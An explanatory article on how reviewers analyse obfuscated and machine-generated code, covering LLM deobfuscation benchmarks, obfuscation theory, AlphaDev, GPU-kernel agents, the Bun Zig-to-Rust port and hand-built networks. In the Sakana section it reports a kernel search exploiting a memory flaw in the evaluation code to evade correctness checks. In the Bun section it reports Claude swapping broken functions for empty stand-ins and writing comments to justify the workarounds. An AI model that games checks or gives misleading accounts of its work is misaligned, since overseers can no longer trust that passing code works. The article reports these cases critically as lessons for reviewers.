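Newer models do better, at least on familiar programs. Mohseni and colleagues obfuscated 12 standard C programs, including merge sort and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, with fake branches, flattening or both. GPT-5 restored control-flow graphs at least 99.6% similar to the originals when prompted through the deobfuscation step by step. The output of its programs scored between 98% and 100% on BLEU, a measure of how similar two texts are, compared with between 70% and 86% with a plain prompt. On the three most complicated programs, GPT-5's score began to fall after 20 fake branches and was below 80% at 40. The researchers removed the algorithms' names, but a model may still recognise textbook algorithms, an advantage few analysts will have with malware.

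One error from that study would be easy to miss. The original function finds the height of a tree by taking the larger of its two subtrees' heights and adding one. The model's version sums the two heights instead of taking the larger, so it counts the nodes. The code compiles, looks tidy, and gives the right answer on a tree that never branches.

In *JsDeObsBench*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) obfuscated 1,298 JavaScript programs in seven ways and tested six language models and two conventional rule-based tools on undoing the obfuscation. They ran the recovered code, which gives firmer evidence than similarity scores.

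| Method | Ordinary programs that still worked | Malware that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 8% |
| Codestral | 84% | 22% |
| Deepseek-Coder | 64% | 25% |
| JS-deobfuscator (rules) | 84% | 84% |
| Synchrony (rules) | 84% | 86% |

For malware, "worked" means that the recovered program behaved the same way when it ran. GPT-4o scored low there partly because its safety filter rejected many of the requests. On ordinary programs, a single transformation caused almost all of the conventional tools' failures, whereas the models' errors were spread more widely. The models' code was generally simpler, though. Results were worse across the board when techniques were combined. With six, GPT-4o passed 20% of the time and the other models about 2%, and with seven almost nothing worked.

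*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* tested nine models on pseudo-C from obfuscated binaries and compared their output with the original program's pseudo-C. DeepSeek-R1 made code with fake branches much easier to read, reducing a standard measure of reading effort by 63%. But on four of the six obfuscation techniques, its output scored lower for preserving the original's meaning than the obfuscated code it started from. This is partly because the score measures resemblance to the original rather than behaviour, since the benchmark's pseudo-C can't be run. Obfuscated code behaves exactly like the original, so a true measure of behaviour would give it 100%, but it scored between 61% and 86%.

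Encryption seems to stop models that only read the code. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested five models on extracting signs of an infection from malicious code. Four found nearly everything through several stages of restructuring, then failed completely once XOR encryption was added, even though the key was in the code and a short script could have done the decryption. Virtualised code poses a more basic problem because it is often too long for a model's input, according to *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026).

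Reverse engineering remains hard for models even when they have tools. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families disassemblers, debuggers and scripts for 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, not all of them obfuscated. On the hard puzzles, the models mapped the program's structure but then got stuck working out what it did, and few of these runs succeeded even with a larger budget.

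An analyst can still use a model's guess, because the obfuscated program runs and can serve as a reference for differential testing.

### What the theory rules out

All these techniques can fail. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can be perfect for every program, on one natural definition of "perfect". That definition requires the obfuscated program to be a *virtual black box*, meaning that anything someone can efficiently work out from its code could also be worked out efficiently, with almost the same chance of success, just by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs.

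The proof constructs programs that give themselves away. Choose two long random secrets, a and b, and define:

```
C(x): return b if x = a, otherwise return 0
D(P): return 1 if program P returns b on input a,
      otherwise return 0
```

Someone who can only try inputs will see C return only zeros. If a is 128 bits long, it has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, so they can't distinguish C from a program Z that always returns 0. Access to D doesn't help, because D returns 1 only for a program that turns a into b, and they know neither secret.

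Someone who has the code can simply give C to D. The answer is 1 for C and 0 for Z, however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled them, because scrambling must preserve what each program does. To get a single program, combine C and D and add a switch that selects between them. The analyst then feeds the program to itself. (D also needs a time limit, in case P never stops. For circuits, whose inputs have a fixed size, Barak and colleagues needed a more elaborate construction.)

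This does not rule out a weaker guarantee, which the same researchers also defined. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* O rewrites programs so that, if C<sub>0</sub> and C<sub>1</sub> are the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient method can tell O(C<sub>0</sub>) from O(C<sub>1</sub>) noticeably better than by guessing. Suppose C<sub>0</sub> adds two numbers directly and C<sub>1</sub> adds them by moving one unit at a time. After padding to equal size and obfuscation, nobody could feasibly determine which one the programmer wrote.

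The definition doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If every program with the same behaviour reveals a certain fact, the obfuscated version will reveal it too. But obfuscating a plain program hides at least as much as any cleverly scrambled version of it does, provided the plain program is first padded to the scrambled version's size. This is because, if both are obfuscated, no efficient method can tell the results apart.

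Building an inefficient obfuscator of this kind is easy. It can search all programs of the given size in a fixed order and output the first one with the right behaviour, so equivalent programs always produce the same result. The search would take far too long to be useful. Cryptographers proposed efficient constructions from 2013 onwards, but attacks broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction based only on assumptions that cryptographers already had good reason to believe. It is secure if four problems are hard enough. Two involve solving linear equations with errors in them, one concerns groups of the kind used in elliptic-curve cryptography, and one is telling the output of a very simple generator from random bits.

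Neither result changes much in a practising analyst's daily work. Barak and colleagues' theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but it doesn't provide a way to read a particular one. Some secrets can also be hidden well. For example, a program can check a password while storing only a one-way hash of it. The 2021 construction provides no guarantee for OLLVM or Tigress, which don't use it, so a program that resists analysis now may be readable with a better tool later. Even ideal indistinguishability obfuscation would hide which of many equivalent mechanisms the programmer had chosen, but the analyst could still run the program and study its behaviour.

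That mechanism did exist, however, and analysts of obfuscated code depend on it. Looking for a short expression behind a long one makes sense because an obfuscator probably started from something short, and researchers can score a tool by comparing its output with the original program. A trained neural network is also hard to read, but nobody scrambled it, so there may be no short description to find, and an analyst who finds one has no original to compare it with.

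## Reviewing code that a machine wrote

Unlike obfuscated code, code that a machine wrote from scratch has no simpler original version, even when it is short and easy to read.

A search procedure keeps whatever scores best and needs no reason for any particular instruction. A language model will usually supply reasons, but they may be wrong. Either way, the reviewer has to find something that can stand in for a design:

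| Evidence | Code found by search | Code written from a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The score, which is itself a program and so has an exact meaning | Usually none for this particular program |
| Prompt | Usually none | The request and any later corrections |
| Tests | The ones that produced the score, so the surviving code is bound to pass them | Often the same model's work, so they may share its misunderstandings |
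| Reference implementation | Often the slower routine that the search had to beat | Only if the job was to port or rewrite something |
| Logs | Rejected candidates and their scores | The conversation, the commands the model ran and earlier versions |

### A sort with an instruction missing

The best-known piece of code found by search is a routine that sorts three numbers. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system called AlphaDev to write sorting routines in assembly. AlphaDev treats the task as a game in which each move adds one instruction. After each move, it runs the program so far on test sequences and receives a reward based on how correct the output is and how short or fast the program is. For three numbers, AlphaDev found a routine of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version.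 A brute-force search that took more than three days confirmed that no shorter routine works.

The human version is a *sorting network*, a fixed series of comparisons that each put two numbers in order. Call the three inputs A, B and C. The network first orders B and C, so from then on B ≤ C. It then orders A and C, and finally orders the smaller of those two and B. Here is an invented version of the last two comparisons, with one instruction per line. The registers `a`, `b` and `c` start with A, B and C, and `s` is spare.

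```
s = c
compare a with c
if a was larger, c = a         ; c = max(A, C)
if a was smaller, s = a        ; s = min(A, C)
a = s                          ; a = min(A, C)
compare s with b
if s was not smaller, a = b    ; a = min(A, B, C)
if s was not smaller, b = s    ; b = max(min(A, C), B)
```

Deleting the fifth line has the same effect as AlphaDev's change. The first output becomes min(A, B) instead of min(A, B, C), which looks like a mistake because C might be the smallest. But B ≤ C, so C can't be smaller than B, and min(A, B) is always the right answer. The first comparison leaves only three possible orders:

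| Order | Example (A, B, C) | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≤ B ≤ C | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B ≤ A ≤ C | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B ≤ C ≤ A | 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

Ties need a separate check. Suppose the last two lines tested whether `s` was *larger* rather than "not smaller". With all eight lines this would make no difference, and the seven-line version would still sort every example in the table. But given 2, 1, 1, the seven-line version would return 2, 1, 2, losing one of the 1s. A reviewer who tested only distinct numbers would miss this error.

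A reviewer can test this routine completely. It only compares its inputs with each other and moves them around, so its behaviour depends on their relative order, not their size. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, six without ties and seven with them, and a routine that passes all 13 is correct for every input. Few programs can be tested this completely. Mankowitz and colleagues also used AlphaDev to speed up a function that decodes numbers in Google's data format, but there the correctness reward came from 80 example inputs, and passing those is much weaker evidence that the function is correct.

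The condition B ≤ C is an *invariant*, something that is true every time the program reaches a given point. It explains why the shorter code works, and it would do so whoever or whatever had written the code. It isn't evidence of what AlphaDev was "thinking", because the reward measured only correctness and length. In fact, Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a search that makes random edits and mostly keeps those that improve the score. When it started from a near-optimal human program, it reached routines as short as AlphaDev's. (AlphaDev's own search was less blind, since a neural network guided it. Whether that network represented anything like B ≤ C is a question about the network, and the 17 instructions can't answer it.)

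The invariant is still the most useful thing a reviewer can write down, because later programmers can see from it what they mustn't change. If someone pastes the seven lines into a program that hasn't put B and C in order, 2, 3, 1 comes out as 2, 3, 2. The eight-line version would return 1, 3, 2, which is also unsorted but contains all three numbers. AlphaDev's other trick, in a routine for eight numbers, relies on the invariant D ≥ min(A, C), so min(A, C, D) can shrink to min(A, C).

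Mankowitz and colleagues reverse engineered the routines for three, four and five numbers from assembly into C++ and submitted them to LLVM's standard C++ library, whose maintainers accepted them.

Fewer instructions don't always mean a faster program, though. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) timed AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items against a straightforward C++ version. After subtracting overhead, AlphaDev's took about 6% longer with one compiler and 24% longer with another. Each timing comes from a single online run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Newer versions of those compilers turn the C++ into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. Mankowitz and colleagues found that length and speed go together in code without branches. For their longer routines, where length and speed don't go together, they rewarded AlphaDev for measured speed instead.

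### From superoptimisers to GPU agents

AlphaDev belongs to an older family of programs called *superoptimisers*. An ordinary compiler applies a fixed set of improvements, while a superoptimiser searches a space of programs for better code (*Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning*, 2026). Massalin built the first one, which tried every short sequence of instructions. Denali replaced brute force with theorem proving, STOKE makes random changes to x86 code, and Souper and Minotaur work on the LLVM compiler's intermediate representation.

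Most superoptimisers check their results with a solver or a formal proof, which gives a reviewer better evidence of equivalence than a test score does. But the result usually applies only to one fragment with particular constants, and there is no general explanation of why it works. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) describes a system that tries to recover that explanation. It takes one improvement that a compiler missed and infers a reusable rule, including the conditions under which the rule is safe. For the three-element sort, the rule would be to replace min(A, B, C) with min(A, B) when B ≤ C.

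By 2026 much of this effort had moved to *GPU kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic of AI models on graphics processors. Language models now do the searching. An agent reads measurements of where a kernel spends its time, guesses at a cause, edits the code and measures again. SyFI (2026), a team at the University of Washington, entered a kernel contest at the MLSys conference with both fully autonomous agents and agents steered by a person. The team reports that an autonomous entry won one track and the steered entry came second.

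Researchers have also changed how they score such kernels. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), at Nvidia, measure how close a kernel gets to the limits of the hardware, using a benchmark of 235 problems from 124 AI models. They argue against rewarding speed-ups over existing software, because that software may be slow.

Reviewers of these kernels at least have source code. SyFI's agents start from a reference written in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and write first in Triton and then in CUDA, both languages that people program in. AlphaDev and some of the superoptimisers wrote assembly directly, but only for short routines. No system in practical use appears to produce whole applications as binaries without source. If one ever does, its reviewers will need the methods used for ordinary binaries, and there will be no original source for them to find.

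### When the score was wrong

Search finds whatever gets a high score, so the winning code can exploit a flaw in the scoring program. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the "AI CUDA Engineer", which combined language models with an evolutionary search for faster kernels. Sakana reported that the system had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, by a median factor of 1.52, and that a few kernels ran at least 50 times faster than the originals.

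Readers then ran the kernels themselves. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle mistake in the code. He also pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have been a warning.

Within days, Sakana admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

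A test script might compute the right answer with the reference, free that memory, and then give the same memory to the new kernel for its output. A kernel that does nothing will then appear to return the right answer, because the reference's answer is still there. It will also be extremely fast, so a search that keeps the fastest passing candidate will keep it.

An implausible speed is therefore a good reason to look closer. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing any claimed speed with the hardware's limits. Its example multiplies two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on an Nvidia H100, which takes 2 × 4,096<sup>3</sup>, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations and moves about 96 megabytes of data. At the chip's peak rates of roughly 990 trillion operations and 3.35 trillion bytes a second, the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds and moving the data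 takes about 0.03. The two can overlap, so the larger figure is the minimum time, and a kernel that finishes in 0.05 milliseconds has skipped some of the work.

But a large speed-up can be genuine. One of Sakana's 50-fold claims was for multiplying by a *diagonal* matrix, a table that is zero everywhere except along one diagonal. If the original code treats it as a full table, it does about 69 billion multiplications at the size above, when only the 16.8 million that involve the diagonal are needed. The reviewer has to read the kernel to find out whether a speed-up is genuine.

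The hardware check also misses kernels that run at a believable speed but give wrong results. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, notes that the common benchmarks fix the data size, number format and permitted error for each kernel, and test a small sample of inputs. A kernel could pass these benchmarks and still fail on a table of 4,097 by 4,097. Reviewers should vary all of these settings and inputs, and withhold at least some of their tests from the search.

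### A circuit that its diagram couldn't explain

Code alone does not always explain what a system does, though the reviewer has so far been able to assume that it does. The oddest counterexample is in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). Thompson worked with an FPGA, a chip made of small logic cells. A string of bits sets what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes input from. He wanted a circuit that would output one value for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone.

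He left the design to a genetic algorithm. It started with random strings of 1,800 bits, enough to configure a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, loaded each string into the real chip and scored how well it separated the tones. It then bred the next generation from the better strings, with random changes. After a few thousand generations the circuit worked. It had no clock and, as Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) notes, no external components. That is surprising because logic cells switch within billionths of a second, while the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second to repeat. An engineer would normally add a clock to time such a long interval.

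Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding cells at a constant value and measuring the circuit's performance again. Programmers can use a debugger to make the same kind of causal intervention on a running program. Freezing many of the cells made no difference, but freezing a few made the circuit perform worse, even though no chain of connections led from them to the output.

Those cells do nothing on a logic diagram, which shows which cell feeds which and treats each signal as a 0 or a 1. The diagram omits how long a signal takes to travel, what happens at voltages in between, and whether one cell can disturb another through the power supply or by sitting next to it. Engineers normally design circuits so that these details don't matter, usually by making every part wait for a clock. Thompson's search had no such rule and scored circuits on a physical chip, so it could use any physical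 effect that helped. The resulting circuit worked less well outside the temperature range in which it had evolved, and when Thompson moved the same configuration to another part of the same chip.

Someone with all 1,800 bits therefore has all of the "code" but only part of the mechanism, because the rest was in that piece of silicon. Machine code rarely has this problem, since manufacturers take great care to make a processor return the same results whether it is warm or cold. But its speed does depend on the chip. "The fastest kernel" always means the fastest on a particular chip, and a reviewer who wants to know why it is the fastest may have to study the chip as well.

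### Five checks on one short function

A language model's code usually reads well, which makes it tempting to stop at reading. Suppose someone asks a model for a Python function that splits a bill between several people in whole cents, and gets this:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    # The first few people pay any leftover cents, so the shares add up.
    share = total // people
    left = total % people
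    return [share + 1 if i < left else share for i in range(people)]
```

In Python, `//` divides and rounds down, and `%` gives the remainder. For 1,000 cents and three people, the function returns 334, 333 and 333.

The reviewer can start by *inferring invariants*, which means running the function on many inputs and noting what is always true. Tools such as Daikon automate this by recording the values of a program's variables and reporting the relations that held in every run. Here the shares always add up to the total, no two differ by more than a cent, and nobody pays less than a person later in the list. The prompt clearly requires the shares to add up to the total. The ordering may be an accident, and a reviewer who treats it as a requirement is making up part of the specification.

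The next step is to write tests that record what the function does now, including on inputs the prompt didn't mention. With no people, it stops with an error. With a refund of 1,000 cents (a total of −1,000), it returns −333, −333 and −334. The first person paid 334 cents and gets 333 back, while the third paid 333 and gets 334. It's unclear from the prompt whether this is a bug. The test should record the result with a note that nobody has approved it, or the next reader will think it's intended.

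If an older version exists, the reviewer can compare the two. Suppose a model translates this function into the programming language Rust without changing the arithmetic. Rust's integer division rounds towards zero, so −1,000 divided by 3 gives −333 with a remainder of −1. No `i` is less than −1, so everyone gets 333 cents back and the refund totals 999 cents instead of 1,000. The two versions agree on every ordinary bill, so only a test with a refund will reveal the error.

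Some properties are worth proving. When there is at least one person, Python guarantees that

total = people × share + left, with 0 ≤ left < people

Exactly `left` people pay one cent extra, so the shares add up to people × share + left, which is the total. This argument holds for every whole-number total, including refunds. In Rust, the code can go wrong because `left` can be negative. For longer functions, a solver can look for counterexamples, as it does when comparing a decompiled function with its original.

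The comment is a claim about the code. Here the proof confirms that the shares add up, but the same comment would be false in the Rust version. When a model explains in conversation why it wrote something, that explanation is also a hypothesis to test, because researchers have found a model describing a method of addition that it hadn't used.

### Half a million lines with a reference

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes all five checks on a much larger scale. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to free memory by hand, and memory mistakes had caused a long series of crashes and leaks. In May 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. It took 11 days, with about 64 copies of the model working at once, and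 would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source, but he describes the failures in unusual detail.

The old code served as the reference. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that stayed as close to the Zig as possible, so reviewers could read the two side by side. A year of redesign might have produced more natural Rust, but reviewers would have had much less to compare it with.

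Before the translation began, Claude worked out invariants that the Zig code relied on but didn't state. For fields in the program's records, it traced how long the memory had to stay valid and proposed a rule, which two other copies of the model reviewed. The results went into a table for the translators to follow.

Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on either version. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, and says that nobody had skipped or deleted any. But some tests checked for behaviour that nobody needed. One required Bun to report an error for data nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version failed this test because it used less memory per level and read the data successfully.

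The Rust compiler supplied the proofs. In ordinary Rust, it rejects any program that could use memory after freeing it. But about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, often because it calls a C library, and there the programmer has to do some of that checking. Reviewers caught one error that the compiler had missed. The new code asked a C library to close a connection later, then freed the connection's memory at once. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

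The reviewers that caught it were also copies of Claude. Each saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. When told to get everything to compile, the model had replaced some broken functions with empty stand-ins and begun adding long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

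Even so, 19 known regressions got through. Most involved code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, like the division in `split_bill`. Here is one of them, simplified:

```
Zig:    assert(insert_file() == expected)
Rust:   debug_assert!(insert_file() == expected)
```

The Zig line always calls `insert_file`. The Rust line is only for debugging, and the compiler removes it, including the call, from the version users receive. Developers who tested a debug build saw nothing wrong.

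Another regression came from a placeholder in the translation, which set one block size to 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects hit the new limit, which also triggered an off-by-one error that the model had copied from the Zig code.

The rewrite was meant to remove old bugs, and a perfect copy would have kept them all. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last release written in Zig that the Rust version fixes. Wherever the two versions differed, somebody had to decide which was right.

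Some outside evidence suggests that the port is in real use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, examined his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun. He searched its text strings, the first step most analysts take with an unfamiliar binary, and found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files.

### Who reads the code

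Few projects have a million checks to rely on. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests* (proposed changes that normally need a colleague's approval). The company reached its target after ten months, and by the end it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

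The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more changes than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting. Yet the share of changes that the company later undid or repaired did not rise. The code may have been as good as before, or the automated reviewers may have caught the defects. But those rates count only the defects that someone noticed. They don't measure whether anyone still understands the code, which was Naur's concern. The data also come from a single company that was keen on AI and paid for unlimited use of it.

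The value of a quick approval depends on whether the reviewer looked at any evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked drafts that sometimes contained a wrong figure, and could look up the underlying records. The true error rate was 30%. When reviewers were told this, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When they were told that the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. Across the experiment, reviewers corrected the error every time they looked at a relevant record.

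*Counting the Bandages* also cites a finding by Alexopoulos and colleagues that misleading information attached to a code change made language-model reviewers miss defects. Removing the information restored detection, but warning the models about it didn't. This supports Sumner's decision to show his reviewers only the change itself.

A team that wants to stop reviewing a certain kind of change can calculate how many changes it should audit first. If a fraction q of the changes are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all fine is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/q. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% are faulty, the team needs to audit about 300 randomly chosen changes carefully and find no faults.

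## Comparing networks written from a program with trained ones

A reviewer sometimes receives a neural network as an executable. Engineers often compile an image classifier before putting it on a small device so that it runs faster, and the device then holds an executable instead of a file of weights. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a decompiler for such executables.

### From an executable back to a network

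A network's standard steps, such as multiplying by a table of weights, are called *operators*. TVM and GLOW, the two compilers that NeuroDeX supports, turn operators into functions and sometimes merge several operators into one function. NeuroDeX has to identify the operator in each function, find its settings, and recover the weights and the connections.

The sizes of a function's inputs and outputs help show what it does. In one TVM binary, a function checks that its first argument has dimensions 1, 28, 28, 28 and 4, and that its second has dimensions 1, 112, 28 and 28. Since 28 × 4 = 112, the function takes 112 grids of numbers that the compiler had stored in groups of four and puts them in a single list, without calculating anything. Where the sizes leave several possibilities, a language model reads Ghidra's pseudo-C to help choose between them.

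NeuroDeX then runs the executable and collects the weights from memory. Any input of the right size works, because every input passes through the whole network. Few ordinary programs run all their code on every input.

NeuroDeX recovered networks nearly identical to the originals from 88 executables with full-precision weights. Another eight executables came from *quantised* networks, whose weights engineers had rounded to save memory. NeuroDeX could only estimate the original weights of these networks, and the recovered versions' top prediction was correct 72% of the time on average.

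NeuroDeX gives the reviewer a list of operators and a large number of weights, much the same file that the engineers had before they compiled it. The engineers couldn't have explained from that file how the network tells a cat from a dog. In Olah's comparison, the weights are themselves a binary, so the reviewer still has a binary to explain after recovering them.

### Networks with a known answer

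A method for explaining weights is hard to judge when nobody knows the right explanation. One solution is to start with a program and build a network from it. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, does this for *transformers*, the kind of network behind most language models. It compiles programs written in RASP, a small language designed to describe what transformers compute, as Goworek, Hickey and colleagues explain in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026).

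Here is a short program in the style of RASP. At each position in a text, it calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x".

```
is_x  = (letter == "x")
so_far = select(positions up to and including this one)
answer = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the text "axxb", `is_x` is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the answers are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. A transformer has parts called *attention heads*, which let each position take a weighted average of values from other positions. `select` determines which positions go into the average and `aggregate` computes it, so together they become one attention head. The compiler can calculate the weights for that head without training.

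A researcher can apply an interpretability method to the weights of a compiled network and compare the result with the program it was compiled from. If the method fails, that counts against it, because compiled networks should be an easy case. A method that succeeds may still fail on trained networks, which nobody built from separate parts.

### A hash function in 2,500 layers

The trading firm Jane Street published a hand-designed network as a puzzle, with all its weights and very little explanation. The network takes a short text as input and outputs 0 for the example, "vegetable dog", and for almost any other text. The designers made sure that solvers couldn't use training methods to work backwards from a different output to an input that produces it.

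One solver, a university student named Alex, began by plotting the weights of the last layer, which were all whole numbers. Training changes weights by small fractional amounts, so somebody must have designed this network.

The last two layers made sense on their own. The second-to-last layer held three copies of the same 16 numbers, with constants that differed by 1 from copy to copy, and the last layer multiplied the copies by 1, −2 and 1. For one number v and one stored number x, this gives

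f(v − x − 1) − 2f(v − x) + f(v − x + 1)

where f replaces negative numbers with zero. If v equals x, the result is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is larger by a whole number k, it is (k − 1) − 2k + (k + 1) = 0. If v is smaller, all three terms are zero. The formula therefore tests whether two whole numbers are equal. The last layer adds up 16 of these tests and subtracts 15, so the network outputs 1 only when all 16 numbers match.

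The rest of the network had to turn text into 16 numbers, and Alex needed a text that produced the right ones. He converted the network into equations and gave them to a solver, which never finished. He then simplified the network with rules much like a compiler's:

- A neuron with a single input and a weight of exactly 1 only copies a value, so he merged it with the neuron before it.
- If all the weights into a neuron are positive, its sum can't be negative and f has no effect. He passed its inputs straight to the next layer.
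- If two neurons have exactly the same inputs and weights, one of them is redundant.

These rules cut the problem from about 2 million neurons to 75,000. Alex also calculated the largest value each neuron could reach, and found that many could only be 0 or 1. A different solver then ran for a day and reduced the problem to 20,000 yes-or-no variables, but could not reduce it further.

Thinking about the designers finally helped. They had presumably built a puzzle with a solution, yet every kind of search had failed, which suggested a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, such as a hash function. The layer widths also followed a 48-layer pattern that repeated 32 times, as if the network performed the same scrambling step each time. Alex ran some texts through the network, compared the second-to-last layer with the results of common hash functions, and found a match with MD5.

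The network's output didn't match MD5 for texts of more than 32 characters, and finding out why took two days. MD5 uses the text's length in bits, stored in bytes that each hold at most 255. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, or 128 + 256, so the four bytes should be 128, 1, 0 and 0. The network stored 384, 0, 0 and 0, because a neuron has no such maximum. Later layers then split the 384 into eight "bits" with the values 130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

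Jane Street told Alex that the bug was an accident. He could recognise it as a bug because MD5 has a published specification, which a trained network lacks. The bug didn't help him reverse the hash, so he went back to guessing. The answer was two English words, which he found once he had a list of more than 10,000 words to try.

Alex's simplifications relied on exact numbers. In a trained network, a neuron that roughly copies a value might have a weight of 0.97 and several small weights from other neurons. Removing that neuron would change the output slightly, and thousands of such changes could add up.

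### Weights from a language model

Designing a network by hand takes a lot of work. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do it. They also reported that Astra could read and repair networks that others had trained.

The post drew criticism within a day. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objects that the post presents quite different experiments as one ability. The table follows his breakdown, and some of its scores come from *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026).

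| Task | Weights in the network | Help allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | None | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | None | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | A recording of one failure | From 0 of 256 successes to 1,024 of 1,024 |
| Write networks for three small video games | 20,000 | None | Mixed against trained networks |
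| Name the language a small model was trained on | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 runs of the network | Beat a trained network of the same size, but only with runs |
| Find the more flattering of two language models | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| Improve a language model's maths | 800 million | Python and up to 50 runs of the network | From 7.9% to 48.1% |

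Only the first four work directly on the weights without tools. The rest are closer to what a human engineer does with a script, and Honnibal thinks they belong in a separate paper. The distinction matters to a reviewer because a model that needs to run the network is testing its behaviour as well as reading its weights.

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, started a three-day replication the day after the post appeared. Most of their results come from one to five runs. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, two of the models under test, wrote most of the code, and nobody independent has reviewed it.

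### How the Breakout network works

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The version here has a board of 10 by 10 cells, and the network receives six grids of that size. Each grid has a 1 wherever a certain kind of object is and a 0 elsewhere. Two layers of 32 neurons follow, then six outputs for the possible actions. Including the constants, the number of weights is

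(600 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 6 + 6) = 20,486

Astra received the game's rules and source code and had to write all these numbers in one reply, without running anything. It set 815 of them and left the rest at zero. Only six neurons in the first layer do anything. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict which column it will land in after any bounces off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

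A single layer of multiplication and addition can predict where the ball will land because the ball is in only one grid cell at a time. The weight on each cell can be the landing column for a ball in that cell, so the weights work as a lookup table whose entries already account for bounces.

An invented version shows how six neurons could be enough. Let R be the column where the ball will land if it is moving right, L the column if it is moving left, and p the column of the paddle. The first layer computes

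- whether the ball is moving right, and whether it is moving left (1 for yes and 0 for no)
- f(R − p) and f(p − R)
- f(L − p) and f(p − L)

Suppose the ball is three rows above the paddle in column 4 and moving right, with no wall in the way. Then R = 7 and L = 1. If the paddle is in column 5, f(R − p) is 2 and f(p − L) is 4, so one prediction calls for a move to the right and the other for a move to the left. The second layer has to ignore the wrong one:

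```
go right = f(100 × f(R − p) − 1000 × moving left)
         = f(200 − 0) = 200
go left  = f(100 × f(p − L) − 1000 × moving right)
         = f(400 − 1000) = 0
```

The paddle moves right. The weight of 1,000 acts as a switch because no distance on this board is large enough to outweigh it. Two more neurons would cover the other two cases. Astra's actual weights into the second layer are also large, in the hundreds and up to 1,000, and Goworek and colleagues describe its neurons as on/off switches.

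Takehi and colleagues' network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same shape that they trained with PPO, a standard method that learns by playing the game repeatedly. The 25 is probably a poor benchmark, because Goworek and colleagues cite a tuned version of PPO that scored 679, though possibly under different rules. The trained networks scored higher on the other two games, Asterix and Seaquest.

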